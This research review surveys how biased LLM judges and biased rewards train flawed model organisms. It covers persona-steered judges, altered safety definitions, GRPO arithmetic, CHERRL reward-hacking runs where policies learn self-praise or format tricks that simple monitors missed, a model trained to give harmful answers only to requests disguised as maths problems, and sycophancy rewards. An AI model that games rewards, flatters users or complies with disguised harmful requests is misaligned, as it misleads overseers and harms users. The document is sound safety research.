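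### Personas that seemed to make judges more accurate

A persona meant to bias a judge can leave the judge's accuracy intact or even appear to raise it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims with personas modelled on the participants. Each persona listed a person's age, politics, education and other attributes, and yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19.

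| Judge | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters didn't know | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7 |
| Human participants | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8 |

GPT-4o judged about eight points more accurately with a persona than with the default prompt, but the gain may well come from other rules in the persona prompt. That prompt also told the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, to challenge claims without citations, and to notice when a debater repeated old evidence. The default prompt had no such rules. A proper neutral prompt would have kept them and removed only the persona. The accuracy figures also pool mainstream and sceptical personas, which could hide a difference between them.

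Even with a proper neutral prompt, there would be little reason to expect a large drop in accuracy. Before the debates, the human sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream participants 64.2%, so an accurate imitation of a sceptic should be only slightly worse. Many of the claims depend on details that a general attitude doesn't settle, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. A mainstream belief can also mislead, since someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In the experiments on the ten scientific topics, by contrast, the researchers wrote the false statements to follow from the false beliefs, so a judge that kept to its persona was almost bound to be wrong.

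The other instructions in the prompts also differed. Rahman and colleagues told their personas to keep "an analytical and objective tone" and to help determine the truth, while the prompt for the scientific topics included an instruction for judges to set their general knowledge aside.

A persona can also change many verdicts without changing accuracy. In an invented example, a judge is given 50 true claims and 50 false ones and gets 35 of each right. A persona that distrusts health authorities makes it answer "false" ten more times in each group, so it now gets 25 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but a fifth of its verdicts have changed, all from "true" to "false".

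### Checking a persona against real people

Because each persona copied a real participant, Rahman and colleagues could check how often GPT-4o gave the same verdict as that person. When a single adviser argued for one side, adding the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, it made no real difference overall (67.9% without the persona, 66.1% with it), though agreement with sceptics fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. The persona therefore didn't reliably make GPT-4o judge like the person it described, and the extra evidence rules again make it hard to tell what caused the changes.

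If real people with the belief have rated some of the same answers, researchers can use those ratings to correct the persona's average. Suppose a sceptical persona accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and real sceptics rate a random 100 of them. On those 100, the persona accepts 62 and the sceptics accept 50. Subtracting the 12-point gap from 60% gives an estimate that real sceptics would accept 48% of all 1,000 answers.

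This correction helps determine whether a persona exaggerates a human bias. But it doesn't make the judge a better source of training data, because the policy model learns from individual verdicts, and you can't tell from the 12-point gap which acceptances were wrong.

### Do personas produce motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning means processing information to reach a conclusion one wants, such as the position of one's own party. If personas cause it, a judge with a partisan persona might rate the same argument as strong or weak depending on which side it helps, even without instructions to rate arguments unfairly.

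*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) states its finding in its title. Its personas had traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion.

One study repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 with ten language models, mostly without personas. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and this made them follow their party's position more closely. Others had to justify their opinion of the law, which had no such effect. The models received the same texts and questions. If the models reasoned as people do, their average support should have varied across the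 conditions in the same pattern as people's.

Pate and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The best result was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Most other results were much lower, and several were negative.

Pate and colleagues then added demographic personas to one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, using some of the models. The personas matched the original participants' mix of party, ideology, income and seven other traits. All correlations with the human results were below 0.24, and none was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that motivational cues don't affect even models with personas.

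Both findings could be right, however, because Dash and colleagues ask whether a model's output depends on the persona, while Pate and colleagues ask whether its average answer responds to cues in the text as human averages did. If Republican personas always supported fracking and Democratic ones always opposed it, the persona would determine the answer, but the average over a fixed mix of personas would be the same in every condition.

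The test with demographics was also weak. It covered one experiment with 12 conditions, and without personas the models supported the technologies in almost all of them, which left little variation to compare with the human results. Pate and colleagues report that adding the personas changed the models' answers, but not in a way that matched the human pattern. Their results are therefore no reason to doubt that a persona can bias a judge.

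A persona may not reproduce the circumstances in which people become biased. In another of the original experiments, people followed their party's position only when the text described the parties as polarised. A judge with a partisan persona might always favour its side, or never do so. Researchers who want a bias that appears only under certain conditions would be safer writing those conditions into the prompt.

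Political content can also lead a judge to give no verdict. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in the main analysis of all four experiments, and the missing answers weren't random. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer, but only when it was told it would have to justify a party affiliation. Asking for reasons before the number reduced the problem, and the prompt for the scientific topics forbade refusals. Researchers who use a persona should count missing verdicts separately for each type of input, because a judge that skips the most charged answers leaves the policy model with few examples of the intended bias.

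## When the instruction contradicts the judge's training

Developers train most chatbots heavily on which content is harmful, so safety is a good subject for testing whether a prompt can override a judge's training. Alloula and colleagues tested this by changing the definition of "unsafe".

### Five definitions of "unsafe"

Their main dataset has 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had noted whether each request touched on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate, and whether it did so neutrally or harmfully. The researchers could use these notes to work out the correct label under any definition they wrote.

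Each judge labelled the requests as safe or unsafe under five conditions. The last two columns show the correct labels for two sample requests.

| Condition | What counts as unsafe | Asks for self-harm support services | Encourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | Not stated | – | – |
| Standard | Harmful treatment of any of the five topics | Safe | Unsafe |
| Variant A | As standard, but any mention of self-harm is safe and any mention of sexual content is unsafe | Safe | Safe |
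| Variant B | Any mention of the five topics, even a neutral one | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Absurd | Any mention of a ball sport | Safe | Safe |

Ten of the 13 judges were general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command A, Command R, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-OSS-20B and Tiny Aya. The other three, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, were trained specifically to classify safety. Newer models may behave differently.

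Removing the standard definition changed average accuracy by at most about 0.02. Under variants A and B, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although following the new definition required changing more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15, roughly the most a judge could lose by ignoring the new definition completely. If 15% of the correct labels change and a judge keeps all its verdicts, its accuracy falls by at most 0.15.

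Even the 5% may overstate the instruction's effect, because it is a raw flip rate with no rerun rate subtracted, and the researchers saw some variation between runs at temperature zero. Sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the failure, since three rewordings of the standard prompt barely changed most judges' accuracy.

Judges that adapted more to variant A also tended to adapt more to variant B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 across three datasets. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability showed no clear relationship with accuracy, so a researcher who wants a steerable judge can't just choose the one that agrees best with humans. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 13 judges.

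### Why a prior can outweigh the prompt

Alloula and colleagues explain the result by dividing a verdict into two steps. The judge first forms a representation z of the request, which captures its topic and how harmful it is. It then maps z to a label using the definition s in the prompt. Safety training gives the judge a prior for this second step, π(label | z), which is the probability of each label before the judge applies the definition.

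They compare the second step to Bayesian updating, in which new evidence shifts a prior belief. In terms of odds, this means

odds of "unsafe" given z and s = [π(unsafe | z) ÷ π(safe | z)] × w(s)

where w(s) is how strongly the definition favours "unsafe" for that request. Suppose that a judge's prior odds are 99 to 1 that a request for self-harm support services is safe. Variant B calls it unsafe, and suppose that this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 20. The odds are then 20 to 99, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 1% to about 17%, and the judge still answers "safe". If its prior odds had been even, the same instruction would have raised the probability to 95%.

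These numbers are invented, and the researchers didn't measure such probabilities. But the example shows how an instruction could have an effect that doesn't show up in the flip rate. With an open-weight judge, researchers can check for this by reading the probability the model assigns to each label.

Another experiment by the same group suggests that judges use new information in their prompts when it doesn't conflict with something they have learned. It used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which many of the judges were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Irrelevant explanations made little difference. On the multilingual requests, explaining regional terms didn't consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them.

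### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

If the prior is attached to the words "safe" and "unsafe", removing them should make the judges easier to steer. Alloula and colleagues tested this by asking the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. Steerability on the multilingual requests more than doubled, but the judges still changed fewer verdicts than the new definitions required.

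However, changing more verdicts didn't always improve accuracy. The table shows the average balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe items equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers wrote separate versions of the two variants for SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests with models' answers.

| Material judged | A: safe/unsafe | A: 1/2 | B: safe/unsafe | B: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
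| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with answers | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| English requests | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| English requests with answers | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Numbered labels raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but most of the gains were small. The largest was on multilingual requests under variant A, where accuracy rose to about the level the judges had reached under the standard definition (67.2%). Under variant B, accuracy on multilingual requests fell by 19 points, to about chance.

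The numbered prompt also differs from the safety prompt in more than its labels. The safety prompt describes low and high severity for each topic and classifies high-severity requests as unsafe. The numbered prompt leaves out severity and spells out what belongs in each category for each topic. Judges may have followed it better partly because it was clearer. The two prompts gave almost the same accuracy under the standard definition, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the judges did equally well in that case with no definition at all.

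Relabelling takes little effort, so it is still worth trying with a biased judge. In the Great Wall example, the prompt could ask the judge to assign category 1 to answers consistent with what the user already thinks and category 2 to the rest, instead of calling the consistent answers "accurate". The neutral prompt should use numbered labels too, or the comparison will mix the effects of the bias and the labels.

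### A rule against ball sports

Alloula and colleagues used the absurd definition to check whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule. The test used 240 question-answer pairs, with 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects. Most judges scored above 95%. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse, perhaps because their specialised training gave them stronger priors about safety.

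They then used the same rule on the multilingual requests. None mentioned sport, so all counted as safe, including those that would normally be unsafe. Most judges labelled them correctly. Tiny Aya and the two Claude models were the main exceptions, getting 15% to 45% wrong. Nemotron also got more than 15% wrong.

Strong priors alone can't easily explain why the other judges succeeded. Alloula and colleagues describe the ball-sports rule as unrelated to safety training, but calling a hateful request safe directly contradicts that training. If the prior always outweighed the prompt, most judges should have failed this test too.

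One possible explanation is that variants A and B kept the familiar list of topics and changed only part of what the prompt said about them. The list might lead a judge to apply its usual standard, whereas a rule about ball sports makes it obvious that this standard doesn't apply. If so, a biasing instruction should work better when it replaces the whole rubric than when it edits one line. An experiment could test this by wording variant A both as an edit to the standard definition and as a completely new rule with the same consequences.

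### Open refusals and missing verdicts

When judges in these experiments failed to apply a biased instruction, they mostly did so without openly refusing, which makes the failure harder to notice. Alloula and colleagues included a judge's results only if fewer than 2% of its answers were missing or unusable, so open refusals can't account for the low steerability they found.

The researchers left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of some SORRY-Bench tests because safety filtering left more than 10% of its verdicts blank. They attribute the blanks to the content being judged rather than to the altered definitions, so replacing the biasing instruction with the neutral prompt might not restore those verdicts.

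Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the question is put, and a judge that won't state a preference may still show one in its scores. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini declined to say whether atheists or Jews were more moral. When asked to rate the persuasiveness of single sentences from 1 to 7, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

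### Standards that the prompt didn't supply

Judges can also score ordinary writing about as well without detailed instructions. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) compared model scores with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.414 when the prompt asked only about general quality. Naming the criterion raised the correlation to 0.468, and adding its definition and a description of each score raised it only to 0.469.

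The full rubric helped some weaker models more. It raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium. It also helped more with unusual criteria, such as how surprising a story is, than with common ones. This suggests that a rubric helps most when it adds information the judge doesn't already have.

These results don't show that GPT-4 Turbo disregarded the rubric, because a judge that followed it closely would have given similar scores if the rubric matched its existing standards. Murugadoss and colleagues left it to future work to test instructions that contradict a judge's existing standards, and the altered safety definitions are such a test.

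Other work gives more direct evidence that judges replace stated criteria with their own. The studies that Chehbouni and colleagues review found that judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and give some criteria more weight than others without being told to.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges a rule that didn't let them weigh criteria against each other. Each answer either met or failed five criteria. One answer could win only if it did at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to decline to choose. Judges sometimes chose anyway, and in 577 cases they made the same unsupported choice when the order of the answers was reversed. In all 577, they picked the answer that met more criteria, although the rule didn't allow a majority to decide. This count doesn't measure how often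 judges broke the rule.

A researcher who writes a biasing instruction should therefore expect the judge to apply its own standard to any case the instruction leaves out. If the prompt favours agreement but doesn't cover answers that agree on one point and disagree on another, the judge may decide those cases by a consistent rule that isn't recorded anywhere.

### Judges that reward claims they were trained to accept

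Zahraei and colleagues tested whether judges can rate an argument separately from its conclusion. They had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 scored 1, and the opposite claim scored 6. Both were single sentences without evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

The researchers examined the reasons eight models wrote for giving bare assertions scores of 5 or higher. In 88% of these cases, the model noted the lack of support but gave a high score anyway, typically because the claim was generally accepted. In the rest, it cited studies or expert opinion that the argument hadn't mentioned. A model may therefore describe an argument's weakness correctly and still give a score that doesn't reflect it, much as some exam graders listed partial credit and then gave zero.

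None of the four prompts tested, including one that told models to judge rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed, removed the bias for harmful claims and misinformation. Explicit instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

True claims may really be more persuasive, since readers are more likely to accept them. To separate belief from truth, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained the model OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These examples are extreme, and the average shifts were about 1 to 1.7 points. The training was intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones. There were no facts about Anvik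 for the model to know, so the training must have caused the change.

On the Great Wall question, a judge told to reward only the quality of the argument might still mark answer A down because its claim is false. A researcher who wants the judge to favour A would probably do better to state how false claims should affect the score than to ask the judge to be neutral about them.

### Judges that did change their verdicts

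The strongest evidence that some judges can be steered comes from Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient safety policy replaced a strict one. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 61.5% of its verdicts, and Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 35%. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed 59%, always from unsafe to safe.

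Part of the difference from Alloula and colleagues' results probably comes from the test items. Weng and colleagues chose ambiguous items, whose human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard, for half of their main sample from this dataset. Such items make up only about 10% of the full dataset. If the 200 items in the policy test had the same mix as the main sample, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek would then have changed too many (141) and Claude too few (64).

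The instructions also differed. Weng and colleagues' lenient policy only softened the wording of the strict one, for example by asking for "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation. Judges have presumably seen both strict and lenient standards in training, whereas a rule that labels encouragement of self-harm as safe contradicts almost everything they have learned about the topic. But variant B also changed the strictness, and judges struggled with it. No model appears in both studies, so the later models may simply be more steerable.

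An instruction can also override a judge's strong priors about facts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges followed an assigned false belief in about 83% of cases.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, used a narrower test. They took content that broke a rule in the prompt and removed only that rule, which made the content safe, so a judge that relies on the stated rules should change its verdict. Qwen3-4B correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%, even though its developers built it to apply whatever policy it is given. But reasoning doesn't always help. In Zahraei and colleagues' debate-judging test, asking OLMo to explain its scores increased the advantage it gave the true side from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

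Some failures may come from the difficulty of the instruction rather than a conflict with training. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models policies with about 20 rules on average and asked which rules a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or conditions for others. When the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts, the figure fell to 12.9%. The models had no prior beliefs about those concepts, so a conflict with training can't easily explain the drop.

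Getting the exact set right is a strict test. If a model's errors on 20 rules were independent, it would get all 20 right about 54% of the time with 97% accuracy on each rule, and about 12% of the time with 90%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have judged most individual rules correctly even under the invented policies.

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for variant A, because "any mention of self-harm is safe" is a simple rule. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of conflict with the judge's training, researchers could test a biasing instruction alongside two others of similar length and complexity, one that matches the judge's usual standard and one about something it has no standard for. Suppose the judge gives the required verdict 95% of the time when the instruction matches its standard, 90% when it has no standard and 40% when the instruction contradicts it. Most of the failure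 would come from the conflict. If the figures were 95%, 45% and 40%, a simpler instruction would probably help more than different labels.

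## What a model trained on the biased judge learns

A policy model is trained only on the judge's scores, without access to the judge's prompt. It can therefore develop a flaw from an instruction that the judge follows only half the time, and may not develop one even if the judge always follows the instruction.

### What survives the comparison within a group

GRPO compares each answer's score R with the scores of the other answers in its group and converts the result into an advantage:

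A = (R − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to train models on rubrics.

A constant deduction lowers every score and the mean μ by the same amount, so it cancels out. Halving every score has no effect either, because the standard deviation σ halves too. A biasing instruction therefore affects training only through the differences it creates between answers to the same question.

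The table shows an invented group of four answers. Answers 3 and 4 flatter the user, and a judge that fully follows its biasing instruction adds 0.5 to their scores. Each deviation is R − μ, before the division by σ.

| Answer | Flatters | Clean score | Deviation, no bonus | Deviation, bonus always | Expected deviation, bonus half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.075 |
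| 2 | No | 0.6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.075 |

Without the bonus, training reinforces answer 1 and discourages answer 4. The bonus raises the group's mean to 0.85, so training instead discourages the best answer and reinforces the worst.

In the last column, the judge applies the bonus to each flattering answer with probability 0.5. On average, this has the same effect on the deviations as a bonus of 0.25. Answer 3 still scores higher on average than the equally good but unflattering answer 2, so training still favors flattery. But answer 4 is below the mean again, because its flattery no longer makes up for its low quality. If the bonus is α and the judge applies it with probability p, flattery raises the expected reward when it lowers the clean score by less than αp. The policy model therefore learns a milder version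 of the flaw from an unreliable judge, provided that training lasts long enough to average out the noise.

Dividing by σ changes the result slightly. The half-time judge can give the bonus to answer 3, to answer 4, to both or to neither. Averaged over these four equally likely cases, the advantages of answers 1 to 4 are about +0.50, −0.71, +0.47 and −0.26, so answers 1 and 3 are almost equal.

If all the answers in a group flatter, or none do, the bonus is the same for every answer and cancels out. When only 1% of a model's answers flatter, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no flattering answer, so the policy model has to produce one by chance before the judge can reward it.

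Researchers who vary a judge's instructions during training should vary them between questions, not between answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. They score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise comparing those answers would be meaningless.

### Judges that fail on one kind of question

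If the judge always applies the bonus on opinion questions and never on factual ones, and training uses equal numbers of both, the deviations averaged over all questions match the last column of the table. But GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. A policy model that can tell the two kinds of question apart therefore learns from the full-bonus deviations on opinion questions and the no-bonus deviations on factual ones, and can end up flattering people only about their opinions.

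The judge follows its instruction half the time in both examples, so its average compliance can't tell you which flaw to expect.

A model can learn to respond very differently to the same harmful request depending on how it is worded. In November 2026, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and to refuse the same requests in plain wording. After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests rewritten as maths problems, up from 8%. That share barely rose for plain requests, but it rose somewhat for requests rewritten as programming tasks, which were not part of the training.

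The judge saw the plain request and the final answer, even when the policy model had received the maths version, and it scored how fully the answer delivered what was requested. The researchers' rules then rewarded delivery on the maths version and penalised it on the plain version, so the judge had no conditional instruction that it could apply unevenly. A researcher who wants a judge to favour agreement only on opinion questions could similarly have a program choose between I₀ and I₁ for each question.

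The policy model's earlier training also affected how fast it learned. Khursheed and colleagues first trained some copies of the model to follow a set of written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. After 60 steps, those copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, they had nearly caught up. A copy trained without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule doesn't explain the delay. Stopping at step 60 would still have produced noticeably different model organisms from the same rewards.

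### CHERRL: a clean judge and a separate bonus

The most detailed evidence on deliberately biased rewards comes from CHERRL, a training environment that Wang, Hao and colleagues released in June 2026. This is the set-up mentioned earlier, in which a second judge decides whether an answer gets a bonus:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

The first judge gives a rubric score from 0 to 1. The second judge returns b = 1 if it detects the chosen feature and b = 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus. "Unbiased" means only that the score contains no bonus, and the first judge may still have biases of its own.

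The policy model was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. Qwen3.5-27B filled both judging roles, and α was 0.5. The training questions came either from VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions to follow, or from HealthBench. On each dataset, the researchers ran four separate trainings, each rewarding one feature:

- certain words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench
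- a fixed three-part format
- a warm tone, such as a polite or reassuring closing remark
- self-praise, such as a closing statement that the answer meets every requirement.

In six of the eight settings, the policy model learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two, one rewarding a warm tone on VerInstruct and the other the three-part format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean rewards stayed fairly close. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time, which would fit the arithmetic for groups of 16.

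Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the point when two measures had both reached their thresholds. The thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and from 15% to 30% for the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature. The gap is α times the share of answers that receive the bonus, so the first range corresponds to 16% to 24% of answers receiving it. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset.

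The table gives the onset for each of the six settings, with the range across thresholds. The last column gives the trained model's score on a test of the skill it was trained on. That test was IFBench, which measures instruction following, for VerInstruct, and HealthBench itself otherwise.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
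| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, but the slowest flaw took seven times as long to take hold as the fastest. If the researchers had stopped all the runs at step 200, only three of the six flaws would have taken hold.

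### Why the model found some features sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the timing with an odds ratio, which they measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began:

Odds ratio = odds that a successful answer has the feature ÷ odds that an unsuccessful answer has it

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in successful answers, so training for quality makes it more common even without the bonus. If the ratio is below 1, training for quality discourages the feature, and the model takes longer to learn that the feature is rewarded.

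The six runs fit this explanation fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. But the two runs with the lowest ratios were both self-praise runs, so something else about self-praise could explain why they were so slow.

The researchers' follow-up also counts against the explanation. They retrained the VerInstruct format and HealthBench words settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0, and measured the odds ratio over both the first 30 and the first 60 steps. With the original runs, this gives six comparisons between the two settings. In five of them, the HealthBench words had the lower odds ratio, so the model should have discovered them later, but it began exploiting them 183 to 210 steps sooner. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship holds at every bonus size. The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is at the start, which should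 matter a great deal in GRPO.

Bonus size had a clearer effect. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for the HealthBench words, and from step 316 to step 262 for the VerInstruct format. Once exploitation had begun, a larger bonus did not make the format spread faster, and going from 20% to 30% of answers took about 140 steps at every bonus size. The format may have been hard to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

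### What the flaws cost and whether auditors could name them

Training without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six models that exploited a bonus scored lower than the models trained without one. The three trained on VerInstruct and the HealthBench self-praise model fell below their starting scores, while the other two HealthBench models kept a small part of the gain. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets, even though it appeared last.

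General tests could miss this. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct self-praise model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to favor habits the models had learned.

Because the bias and its onset are known, researchers can also use CHERRL to test auditors. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs and asked it to find where the exploitation began. The logs included the questions, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean rewards. The best version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, and 82 of those came from the format run, where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors, which looked at 16 training steps one at a time, raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs.

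Identifying the flaw was harder than finding when it began. Another version of the agent placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step too early, but mistook the flaw for a formatting template. That mistake would have been hard to notice if the bias had not been known.

CHERRL's main weakness is the second judge, because Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately it detects the features. They did validate the clean judge, whose scores differed from human scores by 0.095 on average across 24 sampled evaluation steps. They also had five people label 120 answers for how visible the rewarded feature was, but that tested their estimate of when the onset occurred, not the bonus.

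Errors in the second judge would change what the policy model learns. If the judge missed 20% of self-praising answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the average advantage of self-praise would fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.375. If it mostly missed subtle self-praise, the policy model would learn the blatant kind. The second judge is also a prompted judge, but "Does this answer praise itself?" is probably easier to follow than "Prefer answers that praise themselves", which asks the judge to reward something it may have learned to mark down.

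### A flaw written in code

Where a program can check the answers, the reward doesn't need a judge at all. In August 2026, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, wrote a sycophantic reward for one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on s, which stands for how suggestible the evaluator is:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
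|---|---|---|
| User is right | max(1, s) | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the researchers drew s from the range 0.5 to 1.5. Endorsing a wrong answer earns more reward than rejecting it when s = 1.5, but half as much when s = 0.5.

Harris and colleagues wanted to make models less sycophantic. Their method tells the model the value of s in each training prompt, then tests it with a prompt that describes an evaluator who isn't suggestible at all. Their comparison group, which trained on the same flawed reward without being told s, is more informative for anyone building a model organism. The reward was fully documented and favoured sycophancy whenever s was above 1, but training on it made no measurable difference to Qwen2.5-7B's false-agreement rate, which was 47.4% before and 47.9% after.

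This may be because, under the formula, endorsing a wrong answer earns 1 point on average if every value of s is equally likely, the same as rejecting it. A model that can't see s therefore has no net incentive to become more sycophantic. The model may also have been almost as sycophantic as it could be before training. Its accuracy then was 52.6%, which adds up to exactly 100% with the false-agreement rate. This suggests that the rate is a share of all questions and that the model was already accepting nearly every wrong answer.

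The models that were told s behaved differently: their false-agreement rate averaged 21.6% with the strictest description in the prompt and rose as the description became more permissive. That average comes from nine runs that differed only in their random seed, of which six learned to follow the description and three stayed sycophantic. So even an exact rule, applied without error, can produce different models from one run to the next.

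### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the three ways of building a biased reward.

| | One judge with a biased prompt | Clean judge plus detector | Flaw written in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the bias | Unknown until measured | Set by α, if the detector is accurate | Exact |
| Inputs affected | Depends on the judge | All inputs, apart from detector errors | Exactly those in the rule |
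| Suitable tasks | Anything a judge can score | Features that a judge can recognise | Features that a program can check |
| Resemblance to an accidental flaw | Probably the closest | Moderate, since the bonus is uniform | Usually low |
| What the record contains | The intended bias | The bonus, and a clean score for every answer | The whole reward rule |

Like a prompted judge, a real grader with an unnoticed weakness for flattery would probably reward it heavily in some conversations and hardly at all in others. This unevenness makes the prompted judge more realistic, but it also makes an audit's success rate harder to measure, because nobody knows exactly what the audit should find.

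CHERRL's uniform bonus has the opposite problem. Excellent and terrible answers gain the same half a point for praising themselves, whereas a person or an ordinary judge might overlook self-praise in a good answer but mark down a bad one for it. But the uniform bonus lets researchers see the clean and proxy rewards diverge and tell when the exploitation began, so CHERRL is the better choice for testing monitors that watch a training run.

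Researchers who prefer a single biased judge can get some of the same benefit by also scoring each training answer under the neutral prompt and leaving that score out of the reward. They can then track the realised bias throughout training. This takes two judge calls per answer, as CHERRL does.

### Judges whose prompt set the whole reward

Few published experiments have trained a policy model on one prompted judge and then examined the result. *RewardAnything* includes one with a benign aim. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, using their own judge as the only source of reward. The judge followed a single written principle, which was to favour answers that refuse harmful requests, don't refuse safe ones, and gently offer an alternative when a refusal is necessary.

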